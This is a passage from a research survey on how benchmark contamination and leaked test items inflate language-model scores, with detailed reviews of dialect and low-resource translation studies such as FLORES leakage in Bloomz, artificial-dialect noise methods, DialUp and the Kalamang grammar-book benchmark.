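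Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, put English multiple-choice questions into the training data of language models. In a 124-million-parameter model, twelve copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 points when the model trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but had no detectable effect when it trained on 15 times the recommended amount. When they kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed, larger models gained more than the smallest. Four copies raised accuracy by 6 points at 124 million parameters and by 16 points at both 774 million and 1.6 billion.

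### Separate halves and early leaks

Leaking only one side of a translation had small and uneven effects. Adding 100 copies of the references alone late in training changed the larger model's scores by between −0.5 and +3.4 BLEU, depending on the translation direction. Adding the source sentences alone changed them by between −1.9 and +1.7 BLEU.

Test creators often keep each language in a separate file, so a web crawl may collect the source sentences and their translations without pairing them. Kocyigit and colleagues simulated this by adding each source sentence and its reference translation to the training data as separate texts. Adding one copy of each late in training inflated scores more than adding the reference alone, but less than adding the two as a pair. The effect was larger when the model processed both texts in the same training step.

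The results also depended on when the copies appeared in training. On German to English, 100 early copies raised the larger model's score to about 70 BLEU, but it fell to about 40 by the end of training, compared with 33.6 for the clean model. Late copies caused a lower peak but a higher final score, 47.6. Spreading the copies evenly tended to leave the largest effect, and this is also the most realistic case, because developers usually shuffle their data.

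Bordt and colleagues likewise found that models remembered items best when the items appeared throughout training. In *Hubble*, however, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that 1-billion-parameter models memorised more when all the copies appeared in the last quarter of training. The results may differ because the copies in *Hubble* continued to the end of training, whereas the late leak in the translation study came about 30 billion tokens before the end, which left the model time to forget.

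### Languages the model had not learned

The most important result for small languages concerns Acehnese (spoken in Indonesia and here written in Arabic script), Wolof and Yoruba. Kocyigit and colleagues kept text in these languages out of the training mix, then leaked FLORES items that paired them with English. The table gives the larger model's final BLEU scores for translation into English.

| Copies of each item | Acehnese | Yoruba | Wolof |
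|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Even 100 copies had almost no effect. The scores had risen by only one to three points immediately after the leak, so forgetting does not explain the result. The references were in English, the model's strongest language, so the difficulty was probably with the Yoruba source sentences. A model that cannot distinguish Yoruba sentences from one another cannot link each one to its translation.

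At these scales, leaked test items seem to raise a score only if the model has had some exposure to the language. The study does not show the minimum exposure needed. Hebrew had the least text after Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, and its 1.4 billion tokens were enough. With 100 late copies, the score rose by 15 points from English into Hebrew and by 21 from Hebrew into English. Most dialects fall in the wide gap between no text and a billion tokens.

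Leaked items may raise scores most for languages with a little training text, where a model has learned enough to memorise the items but would score low without them. Kocyigit and colleagues found some support for this in translation, where leaks raised scores more on average out of English, the direction in which the models were weaker, than into English. But the gains did not grow steadily as the amount of training text fell. In order of decreasing text, seeing 100 copies of the test items late in training added 12 points for Russian, 17 for German, 22 for Czech, 18 for Ukrainian and 15 for Hebrew.

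Leaked test items in a dialect may also raise a score when the model has seen no other text in that dialect. A model that knows German can read a good deal of Swiss German, so it might link a leaked Swiss German sentence to its translation. None of the three unlearned languages has such a close relative in the training mix. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with dialects, so the result for Yoruba is not a reason to ignore leakage in them.

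If a parallel test leaks in every language, the inflated scores can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a model's true scores are 30 BLEU when translating from the standard language and 24 when translating from the dialect, a drop of 20%. If the leak adds 15 points to the standard score and nothing to the dialect score, the drop appears to be 47%. If the model reads the dialect well enough for both scores to rise by 15 points, the drop appears to be only 13%.

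### Why Bloomz recalled so much more

The Bloomz experiments seem to contradict these results. Bloomz's inflated scores depended mainly on the target language, and Tan and colleagues attributed them to memorised target text, but in the pretraining study target text alone raised scores only slightly.

The two findings are compatible because a model can recall a sentence without having learned it as a translation. Bloomz recalled target sentences, but its developers had tuned it on FLORES as a translation task, so it had presumably learned each target as the answer to a source sentence. A reference translation that appears alone in a web crawl is not paired with a request to translate.

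Bloomz was also trained on the test items during fine-tuning, and no large amount of new text followed that could have weakened its memorization. Tan and colleagues contaminated Llama by training it on the FLORES pairs in three passes. Each English sentence was paired with ten languages, so it was the correct answer 30 times, while each sentence in another language was the correct answer three times. This may partly explain why the gains were larger for translation into English.

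This may also explain why Bloomz could recall some references from Ewe and Maori, two languages it had not learned. It could have memorised the references through source languages it had learned, and then needed only a name or a number as a cue. In the pretraining study, by contrast, the leaked English references appeared only beside languages the model had not learned. For a dialect that is absent from the training data, a leak of the standard-language version may therefore raise the score more than a leak of the dialect version.

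Other fine-tuning experiments also found that a few copies of a test can raise scores by a large amount. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% on six reasoning tests after fine-tuning on data that included three copies of each test, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on a similar amount of clean data.

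Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, studied translation into German from a language with much less data, hieroglyphic Egyptian, for which only 18,669 training pairs exist. The German references of 16 of the 50 test items also appeared in the training data. Five models scored 29 to 47 BLEU points higher on these items than on the other 34. For 10 of the 16, at least one matching German sentence came from an almost completely different inscription, so the models could have learned the answer without seeing the test's source sentence.

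The gap still overstates what leakage added, because 13 of the 16 items were short medical formulae such as *Werde getrunken* ("be drunk"), which are easier to translate. When Toutou and colleagues removed the documents that the test came from from the training data, the score on the 16 items fell by only 4.6 points. They point out that half of the references also occurred in other documents. But they started this run from a model that had already trained on the removed documents, so it could have memorized the other half.

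### Larger models and other tasks

No one appears to have repeated the translation study with larger models. *Hubble* comes closest in scale, with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, but its tests are in English. In the models trained on less text, a single leaked copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. More training text weakened the effect, and the models forgot items that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

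Forgetting also occurs in larger models. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of several tests partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model, and its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Many more copies may have a lasting effect, however. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which used models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, the effect of 144 copies was still detectable after long further training.

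Leaked items can affect scores differently on tests that require long answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) leaked competition mathematics problems into the training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Ten copies hardly raised the score, but about 100 raised it abruptly, and the gain vanished when they reworded the problems. In the four translation directions in the table above, ten copies were enough to add 7 to 10 points. The translation models were larger, and BLEU also gives credit for a partly recalled sentence, whereas a mathematical answer is either right or wrong.

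The effect of leaked test items on a score can seem to disappear during pretraining and then return after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on five copies of a mathematics test and a coding test, then on more than 23 billion tokens of other text. At that point, these models did about as well as models that had not seen the tests. After both groups received the same clean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the models that had seen the tests usually scored 2 to 4 points higher. An evaluator who checks only the pretrained version of a model could therefore miss an effect that appears in the released version.

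The largest model in these controlled experiments had 31 billion parameters. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented four-choice coding tasks in which the right choice depended on an arbitrary fact, then fine-tuned two models on the facts for half of the tasks at a time. Fine-tuning on a task's fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from a level close to guessing, and the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. The size of the gain reflects the chosen settings, including 32 repetitions of each training record, so it does not show how much an accidental leak would raise a score.

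Figures for current models are less direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models that have only been pretrained). After a model answered a test question, the researchers let it keep writing. If it wrote out another test item's question and answer in full, they counted that item as leaked. Giving leaked items no credit lowered the models' averages over 20 benchmarks by 1.3 to 16.6 points. This probably removed some legitimate points, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. The method also misses items a model has memorised but does not write out, and none of the 20 benchmarks tests translation.

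## Measuring transfer with artificial related languages

To test models on languages that could not have been in their training data, Bafna and colleagues generated artificial relatives of Hindi, German and other languages by changing the sounds and words of existing test sentences. This method also produces a test for every invented language with almost no extra work. However, the original sentences may have been in the training data, so leakage is still possible.

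### Four kinds of change

The method makes random changes, called noise, to text in a high-resource language. Each kind of change has a parameter θ, the probability of changing a given unit of the language.

For sounds, the unit is a character with its left and right neighbours, such as a *d* that follows an *a* at the end of a word. If the program selects this unit, it looks up the sound the letter stands for, picks a similar sound and writes it in the same script. The *d* might become a *t*, which differs only in voicing. Vowels can change more freely than consonants.

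To alter suffixes, the program collects the most common word endings (150 in Hindi) and heavily changes the sounds of those it selects. It treats function words, such as "of" and "the", the same way, because function words in related languages are usually distantly related and similar in length. It replaces a content word with an unrelated, invented word. The program draws the new word's length from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the original word's length, and builds the word from characters that often follow one another in the language.

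Each change applies throughout the text, as a real difference between two dialects would. In one example, the German sentence *Der Satellit wurde von einer Rakete ins Weltall befördert* becomes *Tyh Satellit wurde vän einer Rakete wange Weltall veraumoden*. Bloomz translated the original as "The satellite was sent into space by a rocket" and the altered version as "sent into orbit by a rocket".

To make a test set, the evaluator alters the source sentences or questions and keeps the English references and correct answers. Every artificial language then has the same items, so differences between translators or annotators can't affect the comparison.

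The program can also combine the changes. It applies them in the order sounds, suffixes, words, and a later change can overwrite an earlier one. Suppose the parameter is 0.5 for suffixes and 0.2 for content words. A content word with one of the listed endings then has a 20% chance of being replaced, a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) of getting only a new ending, and a 40% chance of staying the same. As the program replaces more content words, fewer of the suffix changes remain in the text.

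### Placing a real dialect on the same scale

The same four parameters can describe the distance between a real dialect and its standard language. The evaluator needs a bilingual word list and estimates each parameter as

θ = (1/*T*) × ∑ (*C*ᵤ / *T*ᵤ)

where *T* is the number of units, *T*ᵤ is how often unit *u* occurs in the list, and *C*ᵤ is how often the dialect has something different there. For example, if one ending changes in 8 of 10 words, another in 2 of 10 and a third in none, the suffix parameter is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.33.

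The program must also distinguish variants of one word from different words. It counts the edits needed to turn one word into the other and divides by word length. It classes a pair below a threshold (0.5 for German) as a sound or suffix change, and a pair above it as a replaced content word, provided the dialect word does not exist in the standard language. The paper's main text reverses "high" and "low" distance here, but its appendix implies the version described above.

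Bafna and colleagues took their word lists from Google Translate where they could, and otherwise matched words automatically in FLORES translations. Automatic matching makes mistakes, and a wrong match makes it look as if one word has completely replaced another. When they checked 300 entries each for Maithili and Chhattisgarhi, two relatives of Hindi, most parameters changed by no more than 0.05. But the content-word parameter for Chhattisgarhi fell by 0.1 from 0.18, so more than half of its apparent distance from Hindi in content words came from errors in the list.

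### The performance drop

To compare losses across tasks, Bafna and colleagues use the formula

performance drop = ((*s* − *r*) − (*b* − *r*)) / (*b* − *r*)

where *s* is the score on the altered text, *b* is the score on the standard text, and *r* is the score from random guessing. For translation, *r* is zero.

Suppose a model's accuracy on three-way inference falls from 53.3% to 43.3%. Guessing yields 33.3%, so the model has gone from 20 points above chance to 10. The formula gives (10 − 20) / 20, or −50%. As printed, the formula makes every loss negative, but the paper's results show losses as positive numbers, so this would be a drop of 50%.

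The measure becomes unstable when the starting score is close to chance. A model that scores 53.3% on a two-way choice is only 3.3 points above chance, so losing one point counts as a drop of about 30%. Bafna and colleagues therefore left out translated versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, on which Bloomz did little better than guessing in many languages.

### Results with Bloomz

The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Bloomz and seven source languages: Hindi, Indonesian, Arabic, German, French, Spanish and English. The tasks were translation into English (FLORES-200), natural language inference (XNLI) and choosing between two endings for a story (XStoryCloze). Each test had 300 items. The roughly 880 evaluations took about 220 hours on A100 processors, less than 4% of the time Shao and colleagues needed to train one of their models.

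For each kind of change, the average drop rose almost linearly with the parameter, and at about the same rate on all three tasks. Bafna and colleagues conclude that an evaluator could use a dialect's drop on one task to estimate its drop on another. Changing every listed suffix caused an average drop of 50% to 70%, so the model could often still rely on word stems. Even small amounts of sound change caused large drops, but the slopes for sounds and suffixes are not comparable, because changing a tenth of the character combinations alters a different amount of text than changing a tenth of the suffixes.

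Losing content words did more damage than losing function words, but function words differ far more often between closely related languages. Between Hindi and Chhattisgarhi, the estimated rates are 0.67 for function words and 0.18 for content words. The effect appears in a manual check of 70 Bloomz translations from Awadhi, another relative of Hindi. Of these, 27 were correct and 17 were partly correct. Of the 19 that broke down completely, 16 involved changes to both suffixes and function words, and only three involved content words.

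Results varied least for translation. Bafna and colleagues generated ten artificial languages from Hindi and ten from Arabic, using the same settings for all ten in each set. The table shows the standard deviation of the drop, in percentage points, averaged over three kinds of noise.

| Task | Relatives of Hindi | Relatives of Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Inference | 14.9 | 8.9 |
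| Story endings | 12.8 | 16.4 |

The paper's explanation is that translation depends on the whole sentence, while a classification can depend on whether the program happened to change a few key words. Low starting scores also contribute to the variation. Bloomz got 51% on Hindi inference, less than 18 points above chance, so a standard deviation of 14.9% of that margin is only about eight of the 300 questions. An evaluator should average over several artificial languages for each setting, particularly in classification, whereas the paper's main trends use only one.

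Predicting the effect of several changes together is harder. In Hindi, adding suffix changes to word changes lowered translation and inference scores only slightly further, but on story endings the combined loss was roughly the sum of the two separate losses. Bafna and colleagues tested only this combination, so there is no general rule for calculating a real dialect's expected drop from its four parameters.

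### Real languages that lose too little

Bafna and colleagues also tested Bloomz on translation into English from 19 real languages and dialects. A real dialect differs from the standard in all four ways, so the model's score should drop at least as much as it would from any one of them alone. If it drops much less, the model may have been trained on text in the dialect or on the test itself. The table shows 12 of the 19.

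| Language (standard) | Content words | Function words | Suffixes | Sounds | BLEU | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magahi (Hindi) | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 41.5 | 26.5% |
| Awadhi (Hindi) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 37.0 | 34.4% |
| Chhattisgarhi (Hindi) | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 33.2 | 41.1% |
| Maithili (Hindi) | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.7% |
| Bhojpuri (Hindi) | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 32.4 | 42.6% |
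| Malay (Indonesian) | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 53.0 | 11.7% |
| Galician (Spanish) | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 47.0 | −9.6% |
| Occitan (French) | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 38.4 | 33.0% |
| Swedish (German) | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 16.7 | 59.5% |
| Najdi (Arabic) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 48.4 | 12.6% |
| Mesopotamian (Arabic) | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 24.2 | 56.3% |
| Moroccan (Arabic) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 50.2 | 9.3% |

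As expected, the drops are mostly larger for relatives of Hindi that are more distant from it. But the drops for Magahi and Awadhi differ by eight points, even though the two languages have almost the same parameters. Eight points is about two standard deviations for artificial relatives of Hindi, so a smaller difference between a real language's actual and predicted drops would not be a warning sign.

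Bafna and colleagues point out several anomalies, including Galician, Occitan and Malay. The clearest is Galician, on which Bloomz scored 4 BLEU higher than on Spanish. A later study, *DialUp!* (Bafna, Chang and colleagues, 2025), makes it possible to check whether this comes from Bloomz's training, because it tested two other models on FLORES: M2M, a translation system with 1.2 billion parameters, and Aya-23, a language model with 8 billion. The table gives their BLEU scores for translation into English before any further training.

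| Source language | Bloomz | M2M | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 56.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Standard Arabic | 55.3 | 29.6 | 38.1 |
| Indonesian | 60.0 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Malay | 53.0 | 38.7 | 36.5 |
| French | 57.3 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| Occitan | 38.4 | 44.6 | 35.1 |
| Spanish | 42.9 | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| Galician | 47.0 | 37.5 | 35.5 |

Galician scores higher than Spanish in all three models, and the gap is larger in M2M and Aya-23 than in Bloomz. M2M's developers deliberately included Galician, but Aya-23's did not. The more likely cause is the Spanish test text, since Spanish has the lowest score of any standard language tested with either M2M or Aya-23, apart from Haitian in Aya-23. The two languages score about the same on COMET, which gives less weight to exact wording. With the best baseline for each, M2M scores 85.2 on Spanish and 86.6 on Galician, and Aya-23 scores 86.0 and 85.0. The Spanish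 translators may have worded their sentences less like the English. The Galician result is therefore weak evidence of leakage, although it looks like the most obvious warning sign.

Swedish lost almost twice as much as Occitan, although it is about as far from German as Occitan is from French. Occitan's smaller loss seems suspicious, but Bloomz had learned French far better than German, and it had also learned other relatives of Occitan. *Dataset Card for xP3*, from BigScience, the project that built Bloomz, lists Catalan, Spanish and Portuguese in the tuning data, but not Occitan, Galician or Malay. Bafna and colleagues cite Occitan *cambiar*, which looks nothing like French *changement* but matches the Spanish word. A model that knows Spanish can understand it without having seen any Occitan, which is still transfer, but from Spanish rather than French.

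Bloomz performs 11.7% worse on Malay than on Indonesian, and Aya-23 performs 12.0% worse. Since the models had different training data, the nearly equal drops could be due to how similar the languages are, although both models may also have been trained on Malay text from the web.

The Arabic results may contain an error. Bafna and colleagues list Mesopotamian among the anomalies, which they describe as drops much smaller than expected, but in their table it has the largest drop of the eight Arabic dialects. They do not mention Moroccan, which has the smallest drop even though it differs most from the standard in content words. M2M and Aya-23 both score lowest on Moroccan. Both results would make sense if the two dialects' scores were swapped in the table, but this cannot be confirmed from the paper.

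Even with correct scores, a smaller drop than predicted doesn't measure exposure alone. A real content word may resemble a synonym in the standard language, which gives the model a clue that an invented word lacks. French speakers can guess Occitan *qualques* from *quelques*, even if the word list pairs it with *certain*. Errors in the list can also make the dialect look more distant than it is. Both effects would make the real dialect easier than its artificial counterpart.

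The program does not change word order or model familiar words that have changed their meaning. These differences can have the opposite effect, making a real dialect harder than predicted and hiding the benefit of exposure. Bafna and colleagues say the gap reflects both exposure and the benefits of knowing several languages.

### Artificial languages made from a leaked test

The translation experiments have a more serious problem, because Bloomz's developers had tuned it on FLORES. The effect depends on which split they used. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* and the dataset card both mention FLORES translations, but neither specifies the split. Tan and colleagues showed that Bloomz had memorised the 997-sentence development set, but they did not examine the test set.

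Bafna and colleagues do not name the split they used in their 2024 study either, but it was probably the test set. Some of the study's examples, including sentences about a diabetes cure and an Ebola vaccine, match fragments in the examples from *DialUp!*, which used the test set. No available documentation shows whether Bloomz had trained on that set.

Bloomz's scores suggest that it had. On the five standard languages in the table above, it scored 13 to 26 BLEU higher than M2M and Aya-23. It also reached 41.3 BLEU from German, which made up very little of its pretraining corpus and is not among the tuning languages. The 2024 study used only 300 sentences and different prompts, but these differences are unlikely to account for gaps this large.

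One of the paper's examples shows how recall could look like comprehension. In a Spanish sentence about matter, the program replaced the words for "composed", "small" and "particles" with nonsense, but Bloomz still wrote "made of tiny particles called atoms", exactly as in the English reference. Bafna and colleagues classify this as guessing from context, which is plausible because the words for "matter" and "atoms" were still there. But a model that had memorised the reference would produce the same words.

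Such recall could distort a drop in either direction, as a leaked parallel test can. The drop would look too large if the changes stopped the model from recalling the altered text, and too small if they did not. The slope of the trend would then partly measure how much noise it takes to stop the model from recalling the reference.

Recall could also create false warning signs. The program does not protect names, so it can change *Montevideo* to *Montevidyo*, whereas a real dialect usually keeps names intact. The experiments with replaced names suggested that names may help Bloomz recall FLORES references. Bloomz could therefore lose less performance on a real dialect than on an artificial one, even if it has never seen the real dialect.

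The other two tasks, inference and sentence completion, are less affected because Bloomz's developers kept them out of the tuning data. Average drops on these tasks rose at about the same rate as on translation, which is the best evidence that the translation trends are not just due to leakage. But Bafna and colleagues tested the real languages only on FLORES, so every warning sign comes from the compromised test.

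The prompts also differed, naming the language for the standard text but asking for a translation from "a dialect of" that language for the altered text, because this worked better. The drops therefore include any effect of this difference in wording.

### A fairer comparison

An evaluator can avoid leaked test data by starting from new text in the standard language, which is much easier to obtain than new text in a dialect. If the evaluator also keeps the program from changing names and answer labels, and uses the same prompt for every version, the results would give a clean estimate of how well a model handles artificial related languages. Comparing these languages with a real dialect would also require translating the new text into that dialect.

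The closest comparison would use artificial languages with all four parameters set to the dialect's values. Bafna and colleagues print examples of such languages for Maithili, Galician and others but do not report scores for them. Suppose a model's score falls by 45% on average across ten artificial counterparts of Bhojpuri, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and by 30% on real Bhojpuri. Random variation among the artificial languages would be unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. The evaluator could then ask a Bhojpuri speaker which words resemble Hindi synonyms or words in other languages the model knows, and give the artificial languages equally recognisable words. If a gap remained, exposure to Bhojpuri in training would be a more likely explanation.

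Nobody seems to have applied the method to the strongest models of 2026. Those models may reason at length before answering, and could undo regular sound changes as if solving a cipher. A small drop in score would then partly reflect deciphering skill. An evaluator could check this by comparing scores with and without extended reasoning.

### Training on artificial dialects

Artificial languages can also show why a model fails on a real dialect. DialUp, the method from the 2025 study, uses them for training. Bafna and colleagues took 100,000 sentence pairs from Wikipedia for each of six standard languages, altered the standard-language sentences, and fine-tuned M2M and Aya-23 to translate the altered sentences into English. They then tested the models on 49 real related languages. As controls, they fine-tuned the models on the unaltered pairs and on the same pairs with random character and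 word substitutions.

The table shows the change in BLEU for languages that started below 25, averaged over six language families. The last two rows are for a second technique, which replaces dialect words in the input with standard ones and leaves the model unchanged.

| Method | M2M (average 10.7 at the start) | Aya-23 (average 14.0 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on unchanged text | +0.4 | +0.1 |
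| Tuning on random substitutions | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Tuning on artificial dialects | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| Replacing function words in the input | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Replacing content words in the input | +0.5 | −1.9 |

M2M's score on Sardinian rose from 5.3 to 17.3 after tuning on altered Italian, but only to 5.6 after tuning on the same Italian text unaltered. Stray Sardinian in the tuning data can't explain the difference, since both versions used the same sentences. M2M must already have had much of the knowledge it needed to translate Sardinian, but unfamiliar forms were preventing it from using that knowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge came from Italian or Sardinian text in M2M's original training.

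Languages with low starting scores gained the most, and M2M usually gained more than Aya-23. Bafna and colleagues suggest that Aya-23's training data may already have included some of the dialects. That is possible, but a low starting score also leaves more room for improvement, so a small gain is not evidence that the training data included a dialect.

Replacing function words helped the relatives of Hindi most, raising M2M's scores by 12 points on average. This supports the earlier finding that changes in these words cause many failures in close dialects. However, many of the replacements came from word lists that the researchers had built from the FLORES development set, so the technique uses dialect data and its result is not zero-shot. Replacing words also often made results worse for languages the model already handled well, such as French and Spanish.

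Tuning M2M on artificial dialects added only 1 point for Arabic. Arabic spelling often hides differences in pronunciation, and the FLORES test sets are unusually close to standard Arabic. On a measure of how dialectal a text is, they averaged 28%, compared with 59% for the same dialects in another collection, MADAR-26. A small gain on these test sets is therefore weak evidence of how the method would work on ordinary dialect writing.

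A higher score also may not mean that a translation is usable. In one Bhojpuri example, the source sentence says that an antibody treatment was less useful than hoped in preventing deaths from Ebola. M2M's translation was more fluent after tuning, but it described the treatment as very beneficial.

### Sound changes compared with random misspellings

The realistic and random changes compared in *DialUp!* also differed in amount. In one version, the artificial dialects altered 5% of character combinations, 30% of suffixes and half of the function words. The random control altered characters at the same 5% rate but made neither of the other two changes. Realistic changes seem to work where random ones do not, but the greater amount of variation, rather than its realism, could explain at least part of that advantage.

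For a more even comparison, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on German, Italian and Arabic web text. One version used the text unchanged. Another added random spelling errors, with at most one character inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped per word. A third used DialUp's sound changes, adjusted so that words broke into about as many tokens as with the spelling errors. Two more versions varied how words split into tokens or replaced some tokens at random.

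They then kept each model fixed and trained small classifiers on its internal states, using labelled examples only in the standard language. The nine tests in real dialects included recognising names, identifying topics and detecting what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. The average gain in the table covers all nine tests and is calculated from the published scores. The last column gives accuracy on Swiss German requests, one of the hardest cases.

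| Continued training | Average gain in dialects | Swiss German requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.0% |
| Unchanged text | 2.8 | 51.9% |
| Different token splits | 2.2 | 51.3% |
| Random tokens | 2.8 | 51.2% |
| Random spelling errors | 4.3 | 60.0% |
| Sound changes from DialUp | 2.7 | 55.5% |

Srivastava and Chiang report that continued training improved 43 of 45 averages, by 3.0 points overall. Training on unchanged text did about as well as training on text with DialUp's sound changes, so much of the improvement did not require noise. Random spelling errors beat the sound changes in eight of the nine tests, which shows that altered text doesn't have to imitate a real dialect to be useful. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2, another 7-billion-parameter model, spelling errors again did best overall, but the original model was still best at recognising names in German and Arabic dialects.

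The reasons for the gains also seem to differ. After training on text with spelling errors, scores improved most where the model's internal states for a standard sentence and its dialect version became more alike (a correlation of 0.81), and the gains were almost unrelated to improvements in predicting dialect text (0.01). After training on unchanged text, the gains were more closely related to better prediction (0.38). The spelling errors apparently taught the model to ignore differences in form, while unchanged text mainly improved its knowledge of the language.

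Comparing these two versions helps an evaluator see how much unfamiliar spelling lowers a dialect score. Both versions start from the same web text, so any stray dialect in it affects both. On Swiss German requests, the version trained with spelling errors scored 8.1 points higher, while standard German accuracy was 95.5% for both. At least part of the original gap between standard and Swiss German was therefore due to spelling. Across all nine tests the advantage was only about 1.5 points, and the version trained on unchanged text did better in Italian slot filling (finding details such as times in a request) and in recognising Arabic names.

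## Measuring with real languages that are almost absent from the web

Artificial languages rule out prior exposure, but nobody speaks them, and their differences from the standard language are random. An evaluator can instead choose a real language with so little digital text that a model can have learned almost nothing of it, and put a dictionary, a grammar or translated sentences in the prompt. This controls exposure well, but it mainly measures how well a model learns from its prompt rather than how well it transfers to a dialect.

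### The Kalamang benchmark

The best-known test of this kind uses Kalamang, a Papuan language with about 130 speakers, most of them on the Karas Islands in eastern Indonesia. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. Kalamang is almost absent from the web but unusually well documented, because the linguist Eline Visser, a co-author of the benchmark, had published a dictionary and a 500-page grammar.

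According to *Cartridges* (2025), the benchmark supplies the grammar in several lengths, a bilingual word list and 375 translated sentence pairs. An extract of about 50,000 tokens contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the word list. Another, of about 100,000 tokens, contains the chapters that Tanzer and colleagues considered most important for translation. The model then translates 50 sentences in each direction.

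A person who did not speak Kalamang took the same test with the same materials. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for translation from English into Kalamang. The original study's model scored 45.8 chrF and the person scored 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar at once, scored 59.1.

That two-point lead means little, because when Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1, the standard deviation of the score was about three points. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) add in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the test sentences are few, short and easy, and that the person may have learned from them during the test. In Google's follow-up, the same person also rated both their own translations and the model's.

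### What a score without the book shows

To check whether a model's training data included Kalamang, evaluators also run the test without reference material in the prompt. A model with no Kalamang in its training data should fail. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gives this baseline for six models, using chrF for translation into Kalamang and BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human judgements, for translation into English.

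| Model | Into Kalamang, no material | Into Kalamang, half the book | Into Kalamang, full book | Into English, no material | Into English, half the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 31.4 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 | 32.0 | 61.5 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 30.1 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 | 33.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | not tested | 33.2 | 58.3 |
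| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 33.7 | 57.1 |

MiniMax found very little related to Kalamang in its own pretraining data. Other developers' models scored higher without the book, so MiniMax concluded that those developers had probably added Kalamang data to theirs. Exposure to Kalamang should help translation in both directions, but the three models that scored highest into Kalamang without the book scored lowest into English. The differences into English are small, and BLEURT may reward any fluent English sentence. Still, the models may differ in how they guess rather than in their exposure to Kalamang.

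A baseline above zero does not prove exposure to the language. In one example from Aycock and colleagues, a model given no material on the language correctly translated only a name and the borrowed word "fiber". chrF scores also rise when letter sequences match by chance. An evaluator can estimate this effect by scoring each translation against the reference for a different sentence.

MiniMax also ranked the models by how much the book improved their scores, which put its own model, MiniMax-Text-01, first. This ranking favors models with a low baseline, whatever the reason for it. MiniMax-Text-01 came fourth of six on the half-book score.

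### Explanations or example sentences

A grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples, and a model might learn from only one of them. Aycock and colleagues therefore separated the two in the Kalamang grammar and tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on all 100 test sentences in both directions. The table gives the scores in chrF++.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
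|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples, which make up less than a fifth of the book, produced nearly all of the improvement. When translating into Kalamang, models given the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than with the examples alone, but only 0.7 points higher than with a tidier version of the examples that had word-by-word annotations. The explanations alone doubled the score into Kalamang, though they also mention 35% of the distinct Kalamang words in the test. Across 17 kinds of prompt, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt accounted for 84% of the variation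 in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English.

Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models can use grammatical explanations effectively for translation. But with 100 test sentences, a benefit of a few points would be hard to detect. Prompts with more example sentences also tend to cover more words, so the correlation can't show that vocabulary alone was responsible.

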